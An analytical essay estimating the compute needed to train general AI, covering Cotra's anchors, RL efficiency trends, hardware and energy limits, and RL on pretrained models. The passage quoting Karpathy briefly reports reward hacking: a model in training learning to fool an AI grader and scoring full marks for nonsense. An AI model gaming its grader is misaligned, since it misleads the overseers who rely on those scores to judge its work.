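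Algorithmic progress is the hardest of the four to transfer. Some of the gains on language models come from better selection of human text, which doesn't help an agent that learns without such text. Measuring progress in RL directly requires RL tasks, which *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) used. Dorner defined sample efficiency as 1/S, where S is the number of samples (steps of experience, such as frames of a game) an algorithm needs to reach a given score. He read S off the training curves in published papers and, for each kind of task, fitted an exponential to the best result available at each date.

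| Tasks | Efficiency doubles every | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 57 Atari games, learned from the screen | 10 to 18 months | 1.6 to 2.3 times |
| Simulated robots, with exact positions and speeds as input | 5 to 24 months | 1.4 to 5.3 times |
| Simulated robots, with images as input | 4 to 9 months | 2.5 to 8 times |

The fastest rates have the least evidence behind them, because the benchmark for learning from images dated only from 2018. They also can't last. On one task, making a simulated two-legged robot walk, efficiency doubled every five months. Dorner calculated that at this rate, within six and a half years, a single sample would be enough to learn the task, which is almost certainly impossible.

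Needing fewer samples also doesn't always mean needing less compute. Nearly all the improvements came from off-policy methods, many of which do more calculation on each sample. For example, researchers retuned an Atari agent called Rainbow to update its network more often. It then needed less than a tenth as many samples, but one such version used 32 times as much compute on each. If both figures apply to the same version, total compute rose up to about threefold. Most of the methods added far less compute per sample, so the improvements probably saved some FLOP as well as samples, but Dorner did not measure how much.

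Meanwhile, between 2015 and 2020, the most ambitious Atari projects went from training on 200 million frames per game to 90 billion, or from 39 days of play to 48 years. (Dorner's paper gives the first figure as 38.6 hours, but 200 million frames at 60 frames a second is 38.6 days.) Training still got quicker, because the agents played many copies of a game at once. The best median score doubled about every 12 months with unlimited frames and every 23 months with a fixed 200 million. Dorner infers that about half the progress came from training on more frames, and the rest from better algorithms and more compute per frame.

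The Atari results are also evidence against Alexander's explanation that harder tasks show faster progress. Dorner repeated the measurement using the scores of four successive agents as targets. Efficiency doubled every 11 and 10 months for the two earliest and weakest agents, and every 15 and 18 months for the two later ones. The 18-month figure comes from a poor fit, since the record for that score changed only once in three years, but nothing in these data suggests that RL improves faster on harder goals. Published curves also leave out the experience used during development, and later researchers may simply have tried harder to save samples. For the full set of Atari games, the record Dorner found dated from 2018, with no improvement in 2020.

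If each sample takes the same amount of compute, the Atari rates and the 1.49-fold gain in chips together give 2.4 to 3.4 times as much learning per dollar each year. At that rate, the learning a developer gets from a fixed budget would grow tenfold every two to three years. Effective compute for language models has grown tenfold in about one year, and the difference is mostly due to increased spending on those models. For physical robots, Dorner found too few published results on shared benchmarks to estimate a rate.

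## How large a hardware improvement would be needed?

A training run at the evolution anchor would take about 2 × 10^14 times as much computation as training Grok 4 did in 2025. Grok 4's training run used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known in September 2026.

Somebody has probably done a larger training run since Grok 4, but companies rarely publish such figures for closed models. Epoch AI's list of models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP includes no closed model from 2026. If the largest run had kept growing fivefold a year, it would have reached about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by mid-2026. *Slowdown After 2028*, an online analysis of training hardware, estimates that OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, could support about 4 × 10^27 FLOP with the 400,000 to 500,000 chips planned for 2026. That is only eight times the Grok 4 figure, which makes little difference to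 a gap of 14 orders of magnitude.

The time needed to close a gap at a steady rate of growth is

$$\text{years} = \frac{\log_{10}(\text{target}/\text{current run})}{\log_{10}(\text{growth per year})}$$

For the evolution anchor, the top line is 14.3. The table shows the result for each of Cotra's targets at three growth rates, counting from 2025. "Hardware alone" is Shulman and Bostrom's tenfold gain in price-performance every 6.7 years, with a constant budget. "Physical compute" also includes rising budgets and longer runs, and grows by a factor of 3.6 a year. "Effective compute" adds better algorithms, which brings the total growth to a factor of 10.7 a year.

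| Target | FLOP | Multiple of the Grok 4 run | Years, hardware alone | Years, physical compute | Years, effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 20 | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| Short horizon | 10^31 | 2 × 10^4 | 29 | 8 | 4 |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 6 × 10^6 | 45 | 12 | 7 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 6 × 10^7 | 52 | 14 | 8 |
| Long horizon | 10^38 | 2 × 10^11 | 76 | 20 | 11 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 2 × 10^14 | 96 | 26 | 14 |

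If physical compute grows fivefold a year, as Epoch AI's newer estimate suggests, the time to reach the evolution anchor falls from 26 years to about 20. The last column leaves out algorithmic gains made before 2025. Including those made since Cotra set her targets in 2020 would lower each figure by about two years.

The assumed growth rate matters much more than the exact starting point. In 2012, when the fastest supercomputer ran at 10^16 FLOP/s, Shulman and Bostrom wrote that even a century of Moore's law (the steady improvement of computer chips) would not be enough to match evolution. They expected more hardware, specialised chips and longer runs to add only a few orders of magnitude. Some of that has already happened. The Anthropic–Amazon data centre at New Carlisle, one of the largest in the world, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, NVIDIA chips that each perform about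 10^15 FLOP/s. Its total of 7 × 10^20 FLOP/s is 70,000 times the speed of the 2012 machine. Shulman and Bostrom's growth rate would have given a factor of about 120 over those 14 years. Most of the difference came from specialised chips, less precise arithmetic and a budget of $35 billion. But New Carlisle would need 4.5 trillion years at that speed to perform 10^41 FLOP.

### Why the faster trends must end

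The 26-year figure assumes that developers can keep increasing their spending. If chips improved by a factor of 1.49 each year, they would supply a factor of about 28,000 over 26 years. More spending and longer runs would have to supply the remaining factor of 7 billion, and runs much longer than nine months are uneconomic. The hardware for the second phase of xAI's Colossus data centre cost nearly $10 billion. Spending 7 billion times as much would take 7 × 10^19 dollars, more than half a million times the world's annual economic output.

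The 14-year figure also fails, though by less. Over that time, algorithms would have to become about 4 million times more efficient and physical compute would have to grow about 50 million times. Better chips would provide a factor of about 250 of the growth in compute, so spending would still have to grow about 200,000-fold. Starting from $10 billion, it would reach $2 quadrillion, more than 15 times the world's annual output.

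Electricity supply would also become a limit. In a white paper with EPRI, a research institute for the power industry, Epoch AI found that the power drawn by the largest training runs had grown by a factor of 2.2 each year and had passed 100 megawatts. At that rate, by about 2036 a single run would use as much power as the United States now generates, and two or three years later it would use as much as the world now generates.

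The supply of chips sets a similar limit. According to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report that Google DeepMind commissioned in 2025, the largest training run uses about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing power while it is in progress. Training runs are growing by a factor of 4 to 5 a year, and installed capacity by a factor of 2.3. If both rates continued, a single run would need every AI chip in the world after five to seven years.

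### How far runs could grow by 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. That is 400 times the compute used to train Grok 4. The estimate takes the minimum of several limits, each with a wide range.

| Limit | Largest run it would allow in 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at one site (1 to 5 gigawatts) | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across many US sites (2 to 45 gigawatts) | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
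| Chip production | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Delays within and between chips | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

The power requirement comes from scaling up Llama 3.1, a Meta language model whose training drew 27 megawatts:

1. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is about 5,000 times larger.
2. By 2030, chips should do four times as much work per joule.
3. Using 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones should double that again.
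4. A run three times as long needs a third of the power at any moment.
5. Together these savings make a factor of 24, so the run needs about 200 times as much power as Llama 3.1, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

For comparison, the US generated an average of 477 gigawatts in 2023. The later white paper with EPRI projects that the largest runs of 2030 will draw 4 to 16 gigawatts, but it includes no detailed assessment of whether suppliers could provide that much.

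These limits would apply differently to an agent that learns from scratch. The data limit concerns recorded text, images and video, but such an agent produces its own experience in a simulator, which uses part of the computing power. A run may be easier to spread across many sites with ES, because its workers exchange only scores, but delays between successive updates would limit both ES and RL.

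*AI in 2030* is slightly more optimistic, projecting that the largest models of 2030 will use 1,000 times the training compute of the leading models of 2025, or about 5 × 10^29 FLOP if the comparison is with Grok 4. The cluster would cost about $200 billion. Some of the construction is already under way. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to be able to do over 225 GPT-4-scale training runs each month by the end of 2027. A single run using the whole site for nine months would take about 4 × 10^28 FLOP, four times Cotra's lifetime anchor.

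Other work by Epoch AI suggests that growth will slow because larger projects take longer to prepare. A developer can rent $30 million worth of chips almost immediately. Buying up to $1 billion worth takes about half a year, and a new data centre takes one to two years. An investment of $300 billion might require new chip factories, which take four to five years. Investors will probably want to see the returns from one step before they pay for the next, so each delay postpones the following decision. If every tenfold increase adds a year, a developer would get a trillion-dollar cluster in about 2035 instead of 2030.

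This argument applies to a company's whole stock of chips, but training runs can grow faster than the stock for a while. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, counting research, training and running its models. A company with that share can gain at most a factor of 7 to 10 by increasing it.

There was little sign of a slowdown by late 2026. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the computing power of the largest data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is growth of about 3.3-fold a year. Anthropic's spending on computing was growing fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. But these figures cover a period when the largest projects cost tens of billions of dollars, before the longest delays would take effect.

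### What physics allows

A richer world could spend more money and build more power stations, but Landauer's minimum energy for erasing a bit, 2.9 × 10^−21 joules at 300 K, is harder to get around. If each FLOP erased only one bit, 10^41 FLOP at this minimum would take about 3 × 10^20 joules. The world generates about 1.1 × 10^20 joules of electricity a year, so the computation would use more than two years' supply. On Erdil's assumption of 100 to 1,000 erased bits per FLOP, it would use hundreds or thousands of years' supply.

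Real chips are far less efficient. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) calculates that an H100 performs about 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP per joule with 16-bit numbers. It would need 7 × 10^28 joules for the evolution anchor, or about 650 million years of the world's electricity. Epoch AI found in its white paper that the efficiency of leading AI chips improves by about 40% a year. At that rate, a 2026 chip would be about four times as efficient as the H100, which came out in 2022, and would need about 170 million years of the world's electricity.

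Ho and colleagues also estimated how much better conventional chips could become. These chips use CMOS, the transistor technology in nearly all computers. Most of the energy goes into switching transistors and charging the wires between them:

$$E_{\text{FLOP}} = Q\,N + c\,L\,N\,V^2$$

Q is the energy lost per transistor switch, and N is the number of switches per FLOP. Ho and colleagues also use N as the number of wires charged. The wires have capacitance c per metre (how much charge they hold at a given voltage), average length L and voltage V. Each quantity has a range based on physical limits and existing chips. For example, they allowed 30 to 3,000 switches for one operation on 4-bit numbers.

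If every quantity is set to the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale, switching and wiring each use about 5 × 10^−17 joules per FLOP, which gives about 9 × 10^15 FLOP per joule. Ho and colleagues sampled the full ranges at random and got a lower average of 4.7 × 10^15, because in most samples one of the two energies is well above its middle value and makes up most of the total. The result is uncertain by about a factor of five either way.

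They describe this as roughly a 200-fold improvement over the H100, although 4.7 × 10^15 is more than 3,000 times 1.4 × 10^12. The higher ratio includes the switch from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers, which accounts for a factor of 16 because a simple multiplier circuit needs energy in proportion to the square of the number of bits. At a constant precision, the remaining improvement is about 207-fold, and chips that improve by 26% to 40% a year would reach the limit in 16 to 23 years.

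The next table shows the average power each target would require if the run lasted a year. The figures include only the chips, running at full speed. Cooling and other equipment raise the peak demand per H100 from 700 watts to about 1,700.

| Target | On H100s, 16-bit (gigawatts) | At the estimated CMOS limit, 4-bit (gigawatts) |
|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 230 | 0.07 |
| Genome | 68,000 | 20 |
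| Medium horizon | 680,000 | 200 |
| Long horizon | 2 × 10^9 | 670,000 |
| Evolution | 2 × 10^12 | 7 × 10^8 |

At the CMOS limit, the short-horizon run would need less power than many existing data centres use, and the genome run would need slightly more than the 16 gigawatts at the top of the forecasts for 2030. A medium-horizon run would need about 40% of current US electricity generation, which is conceivable for a national project. The long-horizon run would need nearly 200 times the world's average electricity generation of about 3,500 gigawatts, and the evolution anchor would need about five times the power of all the sunlight the Earth absorbs.

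These figures assume that 4-bit numbers are precise enough for the whole run. Researchers have proposed ways to train networks with 4-bit numbers. If a run needed 16-bit numbers, it would use 16 times as much energy, and the medium-horizon run would take nearly all the world's electricity.

Energy also limits how cheap computing can become. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $30,000 in 2023 and the cost of its electricity over five years at about $3,000. Even if the chip were free, computing would be only about 11 times cheaper. At the CMOS limit and ten cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar of electricity buys 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP. That is about 35,000 times what a dollar buys with an H100, including the gain from 4-bit numbers. A tenfold improvement every 6.7 years would reach that limit in about 30 years. The trend behind the 96-year figure would therefore end long before reaching the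 evolution anchor, unless electricity became much cheaper or a different kind of computer replaced CMOS.

Reversible computing is the main candidate for getting below these energy limits. An ordinary chip loses most of the energy stored in a transistor as heat each time it discharges. A reversible chip would recover much of that energy and would rarely erase information. Landauer's principle sets a minimum only for erasure, so such a chip could in principle use less energy per FLOP than the Landauer figure above. Ho and colleagues leave reversible designs out of their estimate because they would require substantially different chips.

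Reversible computing would still require an enormous number of chips. Recovering energy generally requires slower switching, so each chip would do less work per second. Even at the H100's full speed, performing 10^41 FLOP in a year would take 3 × 10^18 chips, or about 400 million for every person alive.

### What algorithms would have to supply

Whether hardware could reach a target depends on how long developers have. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP in 2030 would exceed only the lifetime anchor. A more distant ceiling is about 1.7 × 10^35 FLOP, which assumes that CMOS chips reach their estimated limit and that somebody spends a trillion dollars on electricity for one run. That run would use a third of the electricity the world generates in a year. The table shows how many times more efficient algorithms would have to be to make up the remaining shortfall.

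| Target | With 2 × 10^29 FLOP in 2030 | With 1.7 × 10^35 FLOP at the CMOS limit |
|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 50 | No gain needed |
| Genome | 15,000 | No gain needed |
| Medium horizon | 150,000 | No gain needed |
| Long horizon | 5 × 10^8 | 600 |
| Evolution | 5 × 10^11 | 600,000 |

All algorithmic progress since 2020 counts towards these factors. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the disputed estimate for language models, the gain from 2020 to 2030 is about 59,000-fold. That would be enough for the genome anchor and would come within a factor of three of the medium-horizon target. If each sample takes the same amount of compute, the Atari results suggest a slower gain of 1.6 to 2.3 times a year for RL from scratch, or 110-fold to 4,100-fold over ten years. Only the short-horizon target would then be within reach in 2030.

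The long-horizon target would still be far off in 2030 at any of these rates. With hardware at the CMOS limit, reaching it would require a 600-fold algorithmic gain, well below the 10,000-fold cap that Cotra thought plausible. The target could therefore become feasible around the middle of the century or later, but reaching it would cost a trillion dollars and use a third of the world's electricity for a year.

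The evolution anchor would need a 600,000-fold gain at the CMOS limit, which is above Cotra's cap of 100,000. Shulman and Bostrom considered savings of five and ten orders of magnitude from a more efficient search. The smaller saving would fall just short even at the CMOS limit. The larger one would be more than enough at that limit but would still leave a gap of about 50-fold in 2030.

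## Did reinforcement learning on pretrained models avoid the gap?

Training Grok 4 used about a twentieth of the computation in Cotra's lowest target, yet models of its generation could write software and solve hard mathematics problems. Their developers first pretrained each model to predict human text, then used RL on tasks where a computer can check the result, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer. The argument from computing requirements doesn't cover this route, in which RL starts from pretrained rather than random parameters.

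### A policy that sometimes succeeds

RL can reinforce a success only after it has happened. GRPO and similar methods compare a group of answers to one problem, so the problem contributes nothing to the update if the answers are all wrong or all right. The table shows how often a group of 16 answers includes both right and wrong ones.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Groups of 16 with both right and wrong answers | Attempts needed for a 95% chance of at least one success | Average information per attempt |
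|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 81% | 29 | 0.47 bits |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 299 | 0.08 bits |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 2,995 | 0.01 bits |
| 1 in a million | 0.0016% | 3 million | 0.00002 bits |

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) mostly used batches of 48 problems, with 16 answers to each. If the model solved each problem one time in ten, it would learn from about 39 of the 48. If it solved each problem one time in a million, it would need about 1,300 batches, on average, to find one problem it could learn from.

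Rare success also makes each update smaller. Suppose one parameter θ controls the chance of success p through p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The slope of p with respect to θ is p(1 − p), which is 0.09 when p is one in ten and about 0.000001 when p is one in a million. Even an exact gradient would be about 90,000 times smaller in the second case. Standardising the scores partly offsets this, but only in groups that contain a success.

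A network with random parameters would succeed far less often than once in a million attempts. It picks each token almost at random, and with a vocabulary the size of GPT-4's, about 100,000 tokens, its chance of producing one particular five-token answer is about 10^−25. A model with 8 billion parameters needs about 8 × 10^10 FLOP to write five tokens, so it would use nearly 10^36 FLOP on average before its first reward. That is over a billion times as much as Grok 4's training run used, for one short answer with no reasoning. Easier intermediate rewards would reduce the figure enormously, since a correct one-token answer turns up about once in 100,000 attempts, but somebody would have to design a series of rewards that leads from random tokens to mathematics. In pretraining, existing text serves this purpose, because the model predicts each token and the correct answer is already known.

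DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, showed how much RL can add to such a starting point with its model R1-Zero in 2025. DeepSeek reported that the pretrained model solved 15.6% of the problems in AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, and that RL raised this to 71%. According to Khatri and colleagues, the RL took 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of the compute that DeepSeek had used for pretraining. (The "Zero" in the name means that DeepSeek skipped the usual step of training on worked examples of reasoning. The model had still read a huge amount of human text.)

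R1-Zero is good evidence that RL can greatly improve a policy that already works sometimes, but it is hardly any evidence that RL could have reached the initial 15.6% from random parameters, which is what the argument about compute concerns. Training compute also leaves out the work of the people who wrote the pretraining text. Engineers who have the text can ignore that work, but the low compute used to train these models doesn't refute the high estimates for learning without the text.

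### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues wanted to know whether developers can predict what more RL compute will buy. They spent over 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on mathematics problems and a model with 8 billion parameters, and found that the pass rate R followed an S-shaped curve:

$$R_C - R_0 = (A - R_0)\times\frac{1}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

C is the RL compute used so far, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling, the pass rate that the run would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the pass rate has risen halfway from R₀ to A. The exponent B sets how steep the curve is.

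For example, a model might start at 30%, with a ceiling of 61%, an exponent of 2 and a midpoint of 2,000 GPU-hours. The researchers' best recipe reached that ceiling, and the other numbers are invented.

| RL compute (GPU-hours) | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | 45.5% |
| 4,000 | 54.8% |
| 8,000 | 59.2% |
| 16,000 | 60.5% |

The first doubling of compute adds about 9 percentage points, and the last adds just over one. After that, more compute adds almost nothing unless something raises the ceiling.

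The largest run used 100,000 GPU-hours. The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000, and the rest of the run closely followed the prediction. For a larger model, they fitted the first 16,000 GPU-hours and predicted the results up to 45,000. Three repeats of a smaller run gave ceilings that agreed to within about two percentage points. The method needs some initial data, since the fits leave out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours. Some of the other recipes became unstable before showing a clear trend.

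The ceiling depends on the model, the recipe and the set of problems. One recipe had a ceiling of 52% when the software that generated answers and the software that updated the model rounded numbers slightly differently. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it to 61%. Longer answers and larger batches also raised the ceiling but slowed early progress, so a developer who judged them by a short run would have rejected them. The larger pretrained model had a much higher ceiling and passed the smaller one's final result with a sixth of the RL compute. What RL can achieve therefore depends partly on pretraining.

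The largest run used at most 9 × 10^23 FLOP, assuming the chips ran at their peak speed of about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s. Grok 4's training used over 500 times more. The test was also easy in one respect, because the researchers measured the pass rate on 1,000 problems held out from the collection used to train the model. They saw improvement on other mathematics tests too, and similar curves when they trained on mathematics and programming together. But they didn't try to predict how far the gains would carry over, so their good forecast of the pass rate on one kind of problem doesn't amount to a forecast of general competence.

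### More attempts or more updates

A developer with a fixed budget also has to decide how to spend it. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, split the total number of attempts C into three factors:

$$C = B_p \times n \times M$$

B_p is the number of problems in each batch, n is the number of attempts at each problem, and M is the number of updates. With 32 problems per batch, about a million attempts are enough for 4,096 updates with 8 attempts at each problem, or 64 updates with 512 attempts at each problem.

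Cheng and colleagues ran about 120,000 GPU-hours of experiments on three models and found that the best number of attempts per problem rose with the budget and then levelled off. Gains came more slowly with more attempts per problem, but lasted longer. In one set of experiments, they tried up to 2,048 attempts, but 512 remained the best choice. They expected a limit like this because extra attempts can't make up for a fixed model and a fixed set of problems.

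They ran separate experiments on easy problems, which the model solved 30% to 60% of the time, and on hard ones, which it solved at most one time in 16. On the easy problems, more attempts mainly made the model more reliable. On the hard ones, they helped it find rare solutions, so that it could solve problems it had almost always failed. More attempts help because a larger group is more likely to contain a success. At a success rate of 1%, a group of 16 contains a success 15% of the time, and a group of 512 does so more than 99% of the time. At a success rate of one in a million, though, even a group of 512 will almost never contain one.

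### The case that RL is too inefficient

Toby Ord estimates that 10,000 times more RL compute improves performance only as much as 100 times more compute at run time. His estimate comes mainly from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. In one, using 100 times more compute to run the model raised its AIME score from about 20% to 80%. In the other, using 100 times more compute for RL raised the score from about 33% to 66%. The gain from RL was roughly half as large, so RL needs about twice as many orders of magnitude of compute for the same gain.

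*How well does RL scale*, the online version of that essay, extends the comparison to pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining compute. Ord estimates that matching one such step takes about 1,000 times more compute when running the model, or equivalently about a million times more RL compute. A million times the compute of R1-Zero's RL stage, assuming the hardware ran at peak speed, is nearly 4 × 10^29 FLOP. That is about twice the largest run that Epoch AI expected to be feasible by 2030. Leading developers already use far more RL compute than R1-Zero did, so if Ord is right, they can't complete even one more step of that size this decade.

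Epoch AI's reply points out that OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes, and that Ord read the slopes from only a few data points. Better algorithms can also change the slope. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, the best recipe gained more than twice as much as GRPO from each tenfold increase in compute. That would remove the whole difference between Ord's two slopes if it applied to o1, but it may not, because those experiments were much smaller. RL was a small part of the total cost when OpenAI trained o1, so the company had little reason to make it efficient.

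Ord also argues that RL supplies far less information per token than text does. In his essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, he estimates that text supplies up to 16 bits per token early in pretraining and about 3 bits later, when the model can already predict most of what comes next. A task that takes a person an hour or two typically takes a model a million tokens, and a single pass-or-fail result at the end supplies at most a millionth of a bit per token.

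Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar complaint in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, comparing RL to "sucking supervision through a straw". He mainly worried that when an attempt succeeds, RL reinforces its wrong turns along with its useful steps. A person would review the attempt and work out which parts had helped. Developers can ask another language model to grade each step, but the model in training may learn to fool the grader. Karpathy described a model that earned full marks for a string of nonsense. He still thought the methods before RL were much worse.

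These objections describe real waste, but counting bits obscures the main difficulty, which is finding successful answers at all. Specifying one five-token answer out of 10^25 takes 83 bits, about 25 times as many as specifying an answer the model already gives one time in ten, but finding it takes 10^24 times as many attempts. Pretraining makes RL feasible mainly by making success common enough to notice. A single bit of feedback can then strengthen a habit that the model learned from text, such as checking its work, and that habit may help with thousands of other problems.

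Ord thinks RL succeeds by sacrificing breadth for depth. DeepMind's agents became superhuman at Atari games and at Go, but training on one Atari game usually made it harder to learn another, and the Go agent couldn't play noughts and crosses. Pretraining, by contrast, covered thousands of subjects that developers hadn't chosen to target. Ord expects further RL to improve the skills that developers train and to bring fewer unexpected gains in others.

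### New abilities or existing ones

Some researchers think that RL only brings out abilities the model gained in pretraining. The best evidence is the pass@k result of Hayes and colleagues and Ba and colleagues, in which some original models overtook their RL-trained versions when given enough attempts.

By contrast, ProRL, a 2025 project that Khatri and colleagues cite, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for 16,000 GPU-hours on a mix of reasoning tasks, and the model came up with solution strategies that the original didn't seem to have. Epoch AI also notes that models trained with more RL can do tasks, including many long software tasks, that earlier versions could not do with any amount of computing at run time.

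The results of Cheng and colleagues suggest how both can be true. Much of the pass@k evidence comes from GSM8K, a set of school math problems that many of these models could already solve fairly often. On easy problems, RL mostly makes an existing skill more reliable, so you would expect a narrower range of answers. On hard problems, RL widened the range the model could solve, given enough attempts.

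The distinction is also less clear on long tasks. Suppose a task has 200 steps and any mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will finish about once in 2 × 10^19 attempts. If RL raises that to 99.9% per step, the model will finish 82% of the time. RL would only have made the model more reliable at steps it could already do, but anyone who wanted the task done would call that a new ability. Practising short tasks first also lets the model succeed at long ones often enough to learn from them.

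### How general the results are

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of a set of unfamiliar games, most of them in fewer actions than people typically need. The games come from ARC-AGI-3, a test by the non-profit ARC Prize. An agent gets no instructions and has to learn the rules and the goal by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores, each from a different harness, the software that passes information between the game and the model.

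| Harness | What the model keeps between moves | Best score | Cost of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Only the notes that it chooses to write | 62.7% | $26,000 |
| Provider Adapter | Its hidden reasoning, with long histories compressed | 99.9% | $19,000 |

The Standard harness is the same for every developer's model, so it compares models more fairly. The other harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own model, and is closer to how customers would use the model. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was just as sensitive to the set-up. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game with similar features switched on, whereas no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness.

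ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and used the median number of actions among those who completed each level as its baseline. With the Provider Adapter harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected efficiency to remain a clear difference between people and AI.

General competence includes learning new tasks quickly. RL agents that start from random parameters typically need millions of steps for one game, or billions for a record score in Craftax. Astra worked out the rules of each game as it played, without any change to its parameters, by writing itself compact notes about objects, positions and plans. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of this ability comes from RL and how much from pretraining. Either way, the slow trial and error happened before Astra started the game. Ord's view that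 RL doesn't produce breadth looks less convincing after this result.

ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, and it does not claim that Astra has it. Unlike most human work, the games have fixed rules and clear goals and always respond the same way to the same action.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures performance on longer tasks. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the model completes at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, an online analysis of an early 2026 update, estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once RL took up a sizeable share of developers' computing and could no longer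 expand from a small base.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), the November 2026 update, added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises MIT Technology Review's account of the update. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models did worse on tasks requiring judgement than on programming. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who commented on the update, was not surprised that models struggle with open-ended work.

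RL is harder to use for such tasks because their results either can't be checked automatically or take too long to appear. The pattern therefore fits the idea that RL improves performance on tasks that can be scored, but doesn't prove it, since judgement may also be harder to learn from text.

Models do worse on real work than their time horizons suggest. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's figures with data OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. On METR's tasks, Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of about four hours at 80% success in early 2026. On work inside the companies, models reached 80% only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's upward adjustment for unclear instructions and faulty tools. He attributes the difference to benchmarks that favour tidy tasks with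 a clear right answer.

But a model with a short horizon at 80% can still complete some longer tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October 2026, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. An agent that succeeds nearly half the time can be very useful to someone who checks the results, even if it is too unreliable to work alone. Success also depended on the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run trained models.

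Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two that score highest on its index of AI capabilities. So models that began with human text don't yet do most of what people can at the level people expect of each other. But they have got much further towards general competence than any agent trained from scratch, with a few hundred million times less computation than Cotra's long-horizon target.

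### The case for learning from experience

David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern RL, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that human text limits what AI can learn. They say that developers have used up most of the best human data or soon will, and that a model can't learn from text what no person has yet discovered. In their view, an agent's own experience has neither limit, because a more capable agent can try harder things and so generate better data.

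Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that proves theorems in a formal language so that a computer can check the proofs. It started with about 100,000 human-written proofs, generated 100 million more through RL, and reached silver-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaGo Zero is a stronger case for doing without human data. It won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had studied human games and defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

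Silver and Sutton want agents to learn over months or years instead of in short separate conversations, and to act in the world instead of only producing text. They also want rewards to come from measured results. For example, somebody would bake a cake and report how it tastes, instead of asking an expert to rate the recipe. An agent that helps a person get fitter could take its reward from their heart rate and sleep.

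In a 2025 interview with Patel, Sutton went further and denied that a language model is even a good starting point. He argued that predicting what people would say involves no goal, and that without a goal, nothing that happens in the world can show the model was wrong. The success of RL on pretrained models is evidence against this. Whatever a language model lacks, it solves enough problems at the start for rewards to improve it, unlike a randomly initialized network.

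The broader argument is harder to assess from AlphaProof and AlphaGo Zero, because a computer can check a proof or score a Go board perfectly and almost instantly. Current models do worst on tasks that have no such check. Measured results would provide one for some of these tasks, but often only after a long wait, which brings back the problem of horizon length.

Pretraining makes that problem smaller. Cotra's long-horizon target assumed that a brain-sized network would need about 10^15 signals. An RL run on a pretrained model needs about 6 million signals if it has 7,400 updates, as many as Khatri and colleagues' largest run, and 768 attempts per update. If each attempt were a month of work at 10^15 FLOP/s, the run would take about 1.5 × 10^28 FLOP. That is 30 times the compute of Grok 4's training run, and well within what Epoch AI expected to be feasible by 2030.

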